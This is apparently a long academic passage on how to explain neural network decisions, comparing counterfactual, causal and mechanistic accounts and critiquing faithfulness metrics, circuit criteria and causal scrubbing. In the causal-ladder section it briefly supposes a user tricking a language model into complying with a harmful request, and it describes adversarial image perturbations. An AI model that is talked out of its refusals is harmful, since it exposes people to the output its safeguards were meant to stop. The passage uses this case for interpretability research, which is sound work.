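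The choice of distance measure has to be justified by what the explanation is for. The model gives income and savings equal weight, and all three statements about it are true, so it provides no basis for choosing among them. Measuring distance inside the model wouldn't help either, since each change moves the score from 40 to 50. If the applicant wants to succeed next time, the distance should reflect how hard each change is for that person, and a pensioner may hardly be able to raise their income. If the applicant wants to check the lender's records, the nearest input should be the most likely correction. Wachter and colleagues defend their measure partly on this second ground, because adding up the changes suits errors that occur independently in different features.

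A foil can also replace a distance measure in determining which counterfactual to give. If the applicant asks why the model approved a neighbour with the same savings of 40 but an income of 60, the answer is income. Wachter and colleagues themselves often prefer several varied counterfactuals to a single nearest one. That seems safer, since an applicant who sees only the savings figure may wrongly conclude that a higher income would not have helped.

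The same kind of search can find a change to an image that people barely notice but that makes a classifier choose a different class. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues describe it as a counterfactual under another name. They suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and that a useful counterfactual has to describe a case that could occur as well as one that is close to the original. That requirement is reasonable when explaining a decision to the person it affects, but an engineer who excluded the altered images would miss a real weakness, because they are accurate evidence of how the classifier behaves.

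### What input counterfactuals leave out

Input counterfactuals cannot distinguish models that differ only in their internal process, as the two multiplication programs do. Suppose a second lender's model uses income and savings to estimate whether an applicant belongs to a group the lender dislikes, and rejects everyone it puts in that group. If the estimate changes exactly where income and savings add up to 100, this model agrees with the first on every application. Any counterfactual about income and savings that is true of one model is therefore true of the other, although most people would object only to the second model. If a model gives the same answer to every input, as the backup network did, this method yields no explanation.

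A single counterfactual is incomplete even as a report on inputs. In the law school data, the explanations for Black students under the preferred measure changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, which showed that the predictions depended on race. The explanations for white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

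Wachter and colleagues accept that their explanations do not convey a model's internal logic, but argue that the people affected may not need it. Such a person may want to understand why the decision came out as it did, to contest it, or to learn what to change. Their argument is strongest for the third aim. An applicant who can raise her savings by 20 needs to know that this will be enough, not which neurons were involved. Even so, the advice holds only if the lender keeps the same model and the rest of her data does not change. They treat the features as independent, but someone who works fewer hours in order to study may lower her income and her savings together.

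The reply is weaker when the applicant wants to contest the decision. A counterfactual about income gives her a reason to check whether the lender recorded her income correctly. It doesn't help her discover that the second lender's model sorts people into groups, because the first lender could truthfully send her the same letter. An accurate input counterfactual can therefore be enough for planning but not for finding out whether the lender had a legitimate reason.

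### The causal ladder

Researchers can also ask counterfactual questions about a network's internal states, and this takes them into the process that input counterfactuals leave out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such questions need stronger evidence than interpretability research usually provides. They use a ladder of three kinds of causal question that Judea Pearl introduced, and illustrate it with a language model that sometimes refuses harmful requests:

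- **Association:** Do certain activations go together with refusal? If so, an observer can predict refusal from them, but the model may not use them to refuse.
- **Intervention:** Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be the only route to it, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.
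- **Counterfactual:** On one particular prompt, a user tricked the model into complying. What change to the activations would have made it refuse that time?

Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its results. In a common example, a researcher shows that changing a component affects behaviour on average, then calls that component "the circuit" for the behaviour.

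Joshi and colleagues also maintain that counterfactual claims about a single case remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. Pearl's method for such claims has three steps: inferring the background conditions that produced the observed case, changing the variable of interest, and working out the result with those conditions held fixed. They reason that researchers who replace one activation with another carry out only the second step.

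### Running the same case again

A researcher can run a neural network twice on the same input, changing one activation the second time and recomputing the later layers. If the network is deterministic, this gives the counterfactual result directly, because the input and weights fix every activation and leave no hidden background conditions to infer. By contrast, a doctor who gives a patient a drug can never see how that patient, in exactly the same state, would have done without it.

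Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful prompts, and 60 after an intervention. If the researchers had tested separate groups of prompts, as in a medical trial, they could report only the two rates. By running each prompt both ways, they might find that 45 changed from compliance to refusal and 5 from refusal to compliance. They would then have top-rung knowledge of whether the intervention changed the model's decision on each prompt. Joshi and colleagues seem to allow this in their refusal example, since they accept that top-rung evidence supports a claim about a single run. The phrase "largely unverifiable" is too strong as a general statement about deterministic networks.

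Random sampling brings back part of the difficulty. Language models often choose each token at random, according to its probability. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.3, and an intervention raises this to 0.6. The program draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below the probability of refusal. On one occasion the model complied, so the number was at least 0.3. With the same number, the intervention would have produced a refusal only if the number was below 0.6. The chance of that is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, rather than the 60% that a fresh draw would give. The two figures differ because the first takes into account the background conditions inferred from what the model did, in this case that the number was at least 0.3. If the program saved the number, a rerun with it gives a definite answer, and if it didn't, 43% is the best available estimate.

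The counterfactual also has to specify what stays fixed. In the backup network, deleting the main neuron gives "yes" if the backup can respond and "no" if it can't. Both results are certain, but the question "what if the main neuron had been off?" leaves open whether the backup can respond. Joshi and colleagues are right to insist on specifying this, but the ambiguity is in the question, so no further experiment would resolve it.

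The greatest uncertainty is what a verified counterfactual means. In another example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher replaces the activations in layer 5 with those from "The Colosseum is in", and the model answers "Rome". If the replacement covers everything that layer 5 passes on, this result was inevitable, because the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the Colosseum prompt. The same replacement would work at any other layer, so it can't show that layer 5 is where the model represents location. Replacing a smaller part of the layer is more informative, but that part may also carry other information, or the network may never produce that mixture of old and new activations by itself.

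Many different changes to the tricked model's activations would probably have made it refuse, just as many combinations of income and savings would have got the loan approved. A researcher can rerun the model to confirm that any one of these changes works, but needs a reason to count it as the nearest before calling it the change that was missing. The applicant's circumstances could supply that reason for the loan, but there is no applicant in the case of activations.

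## Explanation as showing the mechanism, and how the three accounts compare

Someone has to look at the steps between the application and the decision to find out that the second lender's model sorts people into groups. Philosophers called the new mechanists hold that describing such steps is an explanation in its own right. They developed the idea mainly for biology and neuroscience, and several authors have recently applied it to neural networks.

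### Parts, activities and organisation

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting and a finishing condition. The entities are parts, such as the channels in a nerve cell's membrane, and the activities are what the parts do, such as opening to let sodium in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which Craver co-wrote, many philosophers now use a looser definition that leaves out regularity, so a process that happens only once can count. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon and includes only what is relevant to that phenomenon.

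A mechanism differs from a heap in its organisation, meaning which parts act on which. A pile of bricks weighs the same however it is stacked, but rearranging a mechanism can change what it does. In the backup network, b depends on m. If b depended on the input instead, so that b = ReLU(1 − x), the network would have the same two neurons and would still decide "yes" at every input. But deleting m at x = 1 would now give "no", because b would not respond to the deletion.

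In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished between explaining a phenomenon by what led up to it and explaining it by what it consists of. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) illustrates this with a balloon that pops when heated with a hairdryer. The hairdryer triggered the popping, and the gas law, which relates a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume, helps to explain it. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates the fact in mathematical terms. They expand because their molecules move faster and push harder on whatever contains them.

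In the X-ray network, the marker in the corner triggered the positive label. The process that produced the label consists of the neurons that responded to the marker and the connections that carried their response to the output. A highlighted input passage or a counterfactual about income identifies a trigger, while a circuit is supposed to show the process.

In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a minimum standard for explanations of a process. The variables in the explanation must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts, activities or features. The rule that income and savings must average at least 50 meets this standard for the first lender, whose model computes that average. It doesn't meet the standard for the second lender, because nothing in the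 rule corresponds to that model's estimate of an applicant's group. For the second lender, the rule is what mechanists call a phenomenal model, one that describes inputs and outputs but leaves out the causes in between. Siegel and Craver compare such models to the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue".

Siegel and Craver say that Kaplan and Craver's standard requires only some detail about the mechanism. They deny that more detail always makes a better explanation, which is how critics have read Kaplan and Craver. This makes the standard easier to defend, but leaves open how much detail to give.

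### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A network has far more parts than any one behaviour needs, so mechanists need a way to pick out the relevant ones. Craver's test, mutual manipulability, has three conditions:

1. The part lies within the whole.
2. Some intervention on the part's activity changes the behaviour of the whole.
3. Some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes the part's activity.

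Suppose one neuron in the X-ray network responds to the marker, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Changing the image changes the neuron's activation, but changing that activation can't affect the label, so the neuron fails the second condition. Siegel and Craver mention a similar problem in brain scans, where a region may become active during recall only because it receives signals from the region responsible for recall. Suppose another neuron has an activation of 5 for every image. Deleting it may change the label, but changing the image never changes its activation, so it fails the third condition and is a background requirement rather than a step in the decision.

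The third condition conflicts with Woodward's definition of an intervention, which requires an intervention to affect other variables only through the variable it sets. A network's behaviour consists partly of what its neurons do, so anything that changes the whole behaviour also changes some of the neurons directly. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argue that interventions on a whole are therefore always "fat-handed", meaning they alter several relevant variables at once. They also object that conditions stated in terms of interventions suggest that wholes and parts cause changes in each other, which Craver denies. Lewis had also rejected causation between wholes and their parts, since saying a sentence doesn't cause the saying of its first half.

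Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 by separating what makes a part belong to a mechanism from the experiments that provide evidence that it does. In their view, a part belongs if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output, so the experiments test ordinary causal claims. Intervening on the whole means setting its input and observing the part, and intervening on the part means changing it and observing the output. This revised account suits neural networks because they have definite inputs and outputs. A researcher can run a different image through the network and read the neuron's activation, then overwrite the activation and read the label.

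The backup network is still a hard case. Changing x from 1 to 0 changes m, but changing m alone doesn't change the decision, so m fails the second condition of mutual manipulability even though it supplied the whole score. Craver offered the test only as a sufficient condition, so this failure does not show that m is irrelevant. The later view does better when applied link by link, because x affects m, and m affects the decision when b is held at 0. But someone looking for what carries the input's overall effect on the decision would find nothing, because there is no such effect. Mechanists who identify parts by intervention therefore have to specify what they hold fixed, just as Woodward and Halpern do.

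### Looking for mechanisms in networks

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Training gives the parts of a network their roles, so the layout that engineers chose does not reveal what each part does. Kästner and Crook accept that methods for explaining single decisions, including counterfactual explanations, are useful in particular settings, but they doubt that any number of such explanations would show how the system works.

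One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that CLIP relied on it, but not why CLIP used writing to identify an object. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Finding them explains the mistake and suggests which other images would cause it.

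*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how such research proceeds. Researchers break a task into smaller ones (decomposition) and look for the part of the network that performs each of them (localisation). They may then build a working model from their findings (recomposition). Rabiza, like Kästner and Crook, uses the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues studied how neurons detect curves.

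Cammarata's team sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. Simple edge filters fed into neurons for lines, and neurons for lines and rough curves fed into the curve detectors. To check whether the detectors were responding to particular curved objects instead, the team tested them on artificial images and found that a curve's fill and colour made no difference. One team member then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the same plan, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe the plan.

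Rabiza takes the similar responses as a sign that the description captures how the circuit is organised. Two different mechanisms can respond alike, so similar responses alone would support only what mechanists call a how-possibly account, a description of how something could work. The case for a how-actually account is stronger here because the team worked out the circuit's design from the trained network's connections before copying it.

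A strict mechanist might deny that a neural network is a mechanism, because it is a mathematical function that computers usually run as operations on large arrays of numbers, with no separate physical object for each neuron. Rabiza replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch" that deliberately omits the physical details. The Stanford Encyclopedia's term "schema" may fit better, since a sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill, while a schema is an abstract description that can be filled in when necessary. Under either term, the reply is good enough for questions about faithfulness, because the hardware rarely affects which label gets the highest score and a researcher can change an activation wherever the computer stores it.

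### A complete and accurate explanation that explains little

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn these ideas into a definition of what counts as an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must have four properties:

- It is model-level: it explains the network and not the larger system around it, which may choose tokens at random or use other software.
- It is ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
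- It is causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable: evidence could show that it is wrong.

They illustrate the two middle properties with everyday examples. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a series of steps, but the aether does not exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.

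For any network and any input, there is an explanation that seems to meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation, and it is a full trace of the computation. For the backup network at x = 1, it has four lines:

m = ReLU(1) = 1

b = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0

y = 1 + 0 = 1

1 ≥ 1, so the decision is "yes"

A trace of this kind is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Every step matches the network's activations exactly, so the trace is perfectly faithful even by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard, which compares intermediate steps as well as outputs. For a network of two neurons, it is also a good explanation. But a trace of how GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, produced a single token would contain roughly 175 billion multiplications. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a trace is usually a poor explanation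 because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

A trace also lists a multiplication by zero in the same way as the step that tipped the decision, so the reader still has to work out what mattered. Even the fullest description that Craver and Kaplan have in mind would include only the parts and activities relevant to the phenomenon, while a trace includes everything. And because a trace covers only one input, a doctor could not tell from the trace for one X-ray whether the network would use the same neurons on the next.

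An explanation can therefore be completely accurate and still not give people what they asked for. It has to leave things out, and the four conditions do not specify which. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the conditions as necessary and leave the question of what makes an explanation good to later work.

### Which parts, and how much detail

Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists have not answered this question for biology either. The paper's example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter, a signalling chemical, at one end when it receives some at the other. In the textbook explanation, the chemical opens channels in the membrane, sodium rushes in, and a change in voltage spreads along the cell until it triggers the release.

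Franklin-Hall then constructs bad explanations that also describe organised parts changing in a regular order. One cites a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the first step but has no effect on the later ones. Mechanists can reject it by requiring causes and not just correlations. Another divides the cell into four large chunks and states that each chunk changes the state of the next. Its claims are all true and causal, but it explains almost nothing. A third describes the whole process atom by atom.

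The quarter-cells pass the test of mutual manipulability. Changing one of them can change whether the cell releases the chemical, and exposing the cell to the chemical changes each of them. They also pass Craver's other tests for real parts, because scientists can detect them with several kinds of instrument, manipulate them to affect other things, and find them in healthy cells. They would even meet a requirement that parts have stable properties, because the properties that matter to the release are as stable as the release itself. Franklin-Hall compares accepting only the parts that scientists already recognise to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

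The same kind of explanation is easy to construct for a language model. One can divide the layers of GPT-2 small into four blocks of three and report that the first block changed the second, the second changed the third, and the fourth produced "Mary". Each block lies between the input and the output, so Craver, Glennan and Povich's 2021 view does not exclude them either.

Mechanists often respond to the atom-by-atom explanation by saying that one should describe only a mechanism's immediate components. Franklin-Hall objects that "immediate component" has no clear meaning until someone has distinguished components from arbitrary chunks. It is also unclear why one should stop there. If opening up the cell improves the explanation, opening up its parts should improve it further. For a network, this reasoning leads from circuits to neurons to single multiplications, and so to the full trace.

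The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers the complaint about detail by repeating that mechanists want only relevant detail, and that how much is enough depends on what the explanation is for. This is a fair reply to critics who think mechanists value detail for its own sake. It doesn't help with the quarter-cells, which are relevant but uninformative. Siegel and Craver acknowledge that the right level for explaining a mechanism is still an open question. They suggest that mechanists might adapt the idea, already applied to ordinary causes, that a cause should be proportional to its effect.

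Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the most useful reply for neural networks. They reject the assumption that each network has one true division into parts. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as a nerve cell's firing contains the opening of channels, and no level is more real than the others. They propose judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. The four blocks do badly by this standard, because knowing about them doesn't help anyone predict the next name or change it in a controlled way. The account of the curve detectors does well, because it was detailed enough for someone to build a working copy.

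Their proposal also changes how to view a known difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. In one study that Rabiza describes, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method to divide a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A different setting would have produced more or fewer features, and a single feature often splits into several narrower ones. People who expect one correct list of features regard this as a defect. Rabiza compares the setting to a knob that adjusts the resolution, and Williams and colleagues also question whether a correct list exists.

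Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree. They hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and that it would be a miracle if a description predicted the activations at every layer without being approximately true. This argument supports approximate truth but not uniqueness. Suppose a later neuron receives 3a₁ + a₂ from two earlier ones. One can also describe the earlier pair by their sum, s = a₁ + a₂, and their difference, d = a₁ − a₂. The later neuron then receives 2s + d, the same number, and a researcher can intervene on s as easily as on a₁. Both descriptions are true and predict everything that follows, so success at prediction can't show which pair contains the real parts.

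A useful division must still describe the mechanism correctly. Williams and colleagues include intervention among their standards, and an intervention can expose a false account that predicts well. Someone who thinks the table-lookup program multiplies by repeated addition will fail when she tries to change the running total, because the program doesn't keep one. A person's purpose can therefore help to choose among true descriptions of a mechanism, but it can't justify a false one.

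### Comparing the three accounts

The table compares what the accounts require of an explanation and what they imply about the backup network's "yes" at x = 1.

| Account | What an explanation must include | What it may omit | Verdict on the backup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | Factors whose change would change the outcome, and what stays fixed during the change | Anything that could vary without affecting the outcome, and the steps by which a factor has its effect | m made no difference if b can respond, but it did if b stays at 0 |
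| Counterfactual | An alternative case and what would have happened in it | The internal process, and alternatives that nobody asked about | No other input would have changed the decision, but deleting m while holding b at 0 would have |
| Mechanistic | The relevant parts, what they do and how they are organised | The hardware, irrelevant parts, and the inner workings of each part | m supplied the whole score and kept b at 0 |

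All three verdicts are true, but they answer different questions, so together they describe the network better than any one of them. An engineer who wants to know whether she can remove m needs to know what happens when b is free to respond. Someone who wants to change the decision needs an alternative that would change it. Someone who asks how the network arrived at this "yes" needs to know that the score came from m. Neither neuron alone explains why the network decides "yes" at every input, which happens because b makes up the difference whenever m falls below 1.

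The accounts also depend on one another. Craver uses Woodward's counterfactual theory of causes to decide which parts of a mechanism are relevant. Siegel and Craver therefore describe the mechanistic and interventionist theories as companions, with Woodward's theory covering what triggers an outcome and the mechanistic theory adding what constitutes it. Other mechanists, including Machamer and James Bogen, saw more of a conflict. They thought that productive activities, such as pushing or burning, make something a cause, and that counterfactuals add little. Their view is less convincing for neural networks, where nearly every part does the same few things. The neuron with outgoing weights of zero multiplies and adds just like its neighbours, and we can see that it is irrelevant only by asking what would happen if it changed.

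Woodward's condition for a total cause implies that m did not cause the "yes", while Halpern's definition and the mechanistic account imply that it did. People who agree about every activation and the result of every experiment can still disagree about this, because they use "cause" in different ways.

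## What removal and retention tests measure

Faithfulness scores depend on some view of what an explanation should report, but their designers seldom state that view. Most current tests remove either what an explanation cites or everything else, then record how the output changes. How each test calculates its score shows which view it fits.

### Removing and keeping input features

In 2020, Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for explanations that select words from a text x. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it chose, and let R be the selected words.

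comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good result combines high comprehensiveness, which means that the score fell when the words were removed, with low sufficiency, which means that the score stayed up with the words alone.

The two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Take a model with three features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if removed:

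s = 0.6·x₁·x₂ + 0.4·x₃

With all three present, s = 1. The table compares an explanation that names only x₁ with one that names only x₃.

| Feature named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An explanation that names x₁ does better on comprehensiveness, while one that names x₃ does better on sufficiency. Both results are correct. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 0.6 because x₂ has no effect without it, but keeping x₁ without x₂ adds nothing to the score.

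Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a third measure, infidelity, for attributions, which give every feature a number. It is the average of

(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The term φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. This is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Low infidelity is good.

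The same infidelity formula can rank two sets of attributions in opposite orders, depending on which features the tester removes. In the example, the attributions (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) correctly predict the effect of removing any one feature, so their infidelity is 0 if the tester removes one feature at a time. The attributions (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) have an infidelity of (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06 on the same test. But if the tester always removes x₁ and x₂ together, the actual drop is 0.6. The first set predicts a drop of 1.2, so its infidelity is 0.36, while the second set predicts 0.6 and has an infidelity of 0.

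*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses one model with four features and three sets of attributions, and each measure ranks a different set first.

### A common form for the measures

Shanklin and colleagues then write eight measures in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

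Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs are compared with the original, the rule ℓ assigns a value to the model's response to each one, and A combines these values into one number. For infidelity, ℓ gives the negative squared error, so that higher is better, and A takes the mean over the altered inputs. For comprehensiveness, the only altered input is the one without R, and ℓ gives the drop in score.

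The eight measures fall into three families, and each is close to a philosophical account:

- Correspondence measures check attributions against observed changes in the score. Infidelity is one, and another checks only that the two correlate. They fit Woodward's idea that an explanation should show what would happen under various interventions.
- Dependence measures check that the score moves when the tester disturbs the named features. Comprehensiveness is one, and others remove features in order of importance or add noise to the top few. They are graded versions of the but-for test.
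- Retained support and invariance measures check that the named features keep the score up, or that changing the other features leaves it alone. Sufficiency is one. They resemble Strevens's procedure, which drops whatever the outcome does not need.

Like the but-for test, the dependence measures have trouble with overdetermination. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone is enough for a score of 1. An explanation that names only "awful" gets a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst result here, and a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect.

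Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than Strevens's. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "good" and does not contain "not". For "a good film", the word "good" alone keeps the score at 1. It does not guarantee that score, since adding "not" would change it. Deleting words cannot reveal this, but a measure that replaces the other words with random ones might.

The only information these measures take from the model is its scores on the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues require this of any measure that enters the functional. If two models give the same score to every input, any given explanation therefore gets the same results for both, even if one model, like the second lender's, sorts applicants into groups as an intermediate step.

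### One incomplete requirement or several rival concepts

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons the measures might disagree. The designers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness. They may share a concept but fill in its open details differently. Or they may all be estimating the same quantity with different errors.

Shanklin and colleagues reject the last possibility because the functional reproduces each measure's rankings exactly, so the measures define different quantities. They reject rival concepts because every measure uses the same standard of accuracy, the model's scores on the comparisons. The measures differ only in how they interpret the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incompletely specified. They also argue, without relying on the functional, that only a definite statement can be accurate and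 that a highlighted passage isn't one, because it may mean either that the prediction depended on those words or that those words were enough for it.

The evidence from the functional is weaker than it looks, because the measures share a standard partly as a result of how they were selected. Shanklin and colleagues themselves describe a rival view, that an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Measuring that would require more than the model's scores, so no such measure could have qualified. They do limit their conclusion to attributions and selected passages.

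Their independent argument is stronger. People with rival concepts of fairness still disagree after they agree on who got what. To see whether faithfulness is similar, we can state each explanation in full and check whether any disagreement remains. In the three-feature example, "the score would fall by 0.6 without x₁" and "the score would be 0.4 with x₃ alone" are both true, and accepting one gives no reason to deny the other. The same applies to statements about the internal process. "The decision depends on income and savings" is true of both lenders, while "the model computes their average and nothing else" is true of only one.

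The remaining disagreement is about which of these statements people may expect when someone calls an explanation faithful. Shanklin and colleagues think this depends on how people will use the explanation, and they work through the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Their view seems right and seems to apply beyond the measures they studied.

### Three criteria for circuits

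Circuit tests remove and retain parts of the network instead of parts of the input, so they can distinguish models that compute the same outputs in different ways. Wang and colleagues set out three criteria in their study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Let F be the average score difference between the right name and the wrong one, M the full model and C the circuit. They run C alone by replacing every head outside it with an average. C∖K is the circuit with a set of its heads, K, replaced as well.

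- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. With the rest of the model ablated, the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The paper also tested whether each attention head in the circuit contributed. For every head, it found a set K of other circuit components such that, once K was removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value.

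The backup network from earlier shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. Its main neuron m supplied the whole score at x = 1, and its backup b would have taken over if m had failed. In the table, knocking out a neuron means setting it to 0, and F is the network's score y.

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Gap from the full network | Largest gap after knocking out K |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 0 | 1 |
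| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m and b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit containing only b gets a perfect faithfulness score even though b contributed nothing to the decision, because switching off m to run b alone turns b on. Both one-neuron circuits fail the completeness test, because knocking out the circuit's only neuron takes its output to 0, while the full network without that neuron still reaches 1 through the other neuron. The circuit containing both neurons meets all three criteria.

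*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two different circuits are both faithful within a chosen tolerance. Wang and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2. They built a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. It was about as faithful as their full circuit. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but a search for the most damaging sets found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Nobody can fully check completeness for a circuit this size, because its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

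### Causal scrubbing

Those three criteria apply to a list of heads. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what the parts do. The researcher writes down a simpler computation and states which part of the network corresponds to each step. The method then swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, and measures how well the network still performs.

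In Redwood Research's example, the input includes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B computes whether the second is, and part D computes whether either is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C are irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. B's activations should not be interchangeable, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation may come from any input.

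The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that gives the corresponding step the same value as the original input did. It then does the same for the parts that feed into that one, with new random inputs. A single run can therefore mix activations from dozens of inputs, up to 51 in one of the team's tests.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that judges whether parentheses balance. A hypothesis with three claims recovered 72% of the network's performance, while versions with two of the claims recovered 88% and 84%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The team also tested induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35%. After the team allowed information to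 flow along several more pathways, the figure rose to 86%.

A false hypothesis can still pass because the method cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. If every positive X-ray in the dataset carried one marker and every negative X-ray carried another, a researcher could describe a marker detector as a disease detector and the hypothesis would score just as well. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out parts that work against the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

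One team member later wrote that they had been wrong to think they understood the percentages, and that the results had led the team to give up interpretability research. They thought other researchers had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that some explanations of very small models had held up well. The low scores are useful evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but it's hard to say whether 72% is good enough without knowing what the missing 28% is.

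### What to put in place of a removed part

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into any ablation of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to cut whole components, single connections or entire paths
- what to put in place of the removed activations
- at which words of the text to do so
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
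- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. When they varied the choices for the circuit Wang and colleagues had found, some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%, compared with the original 87%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The typical score was well above 100% when they cut single connections at specified words, the version that best matches the original hypothesis.

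The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5 = 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that individual scores varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

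The tester has to choose comparisons, a way to assess them and a way to combine the results, which are the three components of the faithfulness functional. The replacement value has the largest effect on what the score means. Zero ablation replaces a part's activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resampling with its activation on another input. In an earlier example, a neuron's activation was 5 for every image. Zero ablation deletes its contribution, but mean ablation and resampling both replace 5 with 5. Those two methods therefore exclude the neuron from the circuit, while zero ablation includes it. Craver would call the neuron a background requirement.

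Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the right answer was available. The program reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information but resampling preserves it, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic search methods that used resampling had seemed to fail on this network, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues compared their results with the correct circuit for resampling.

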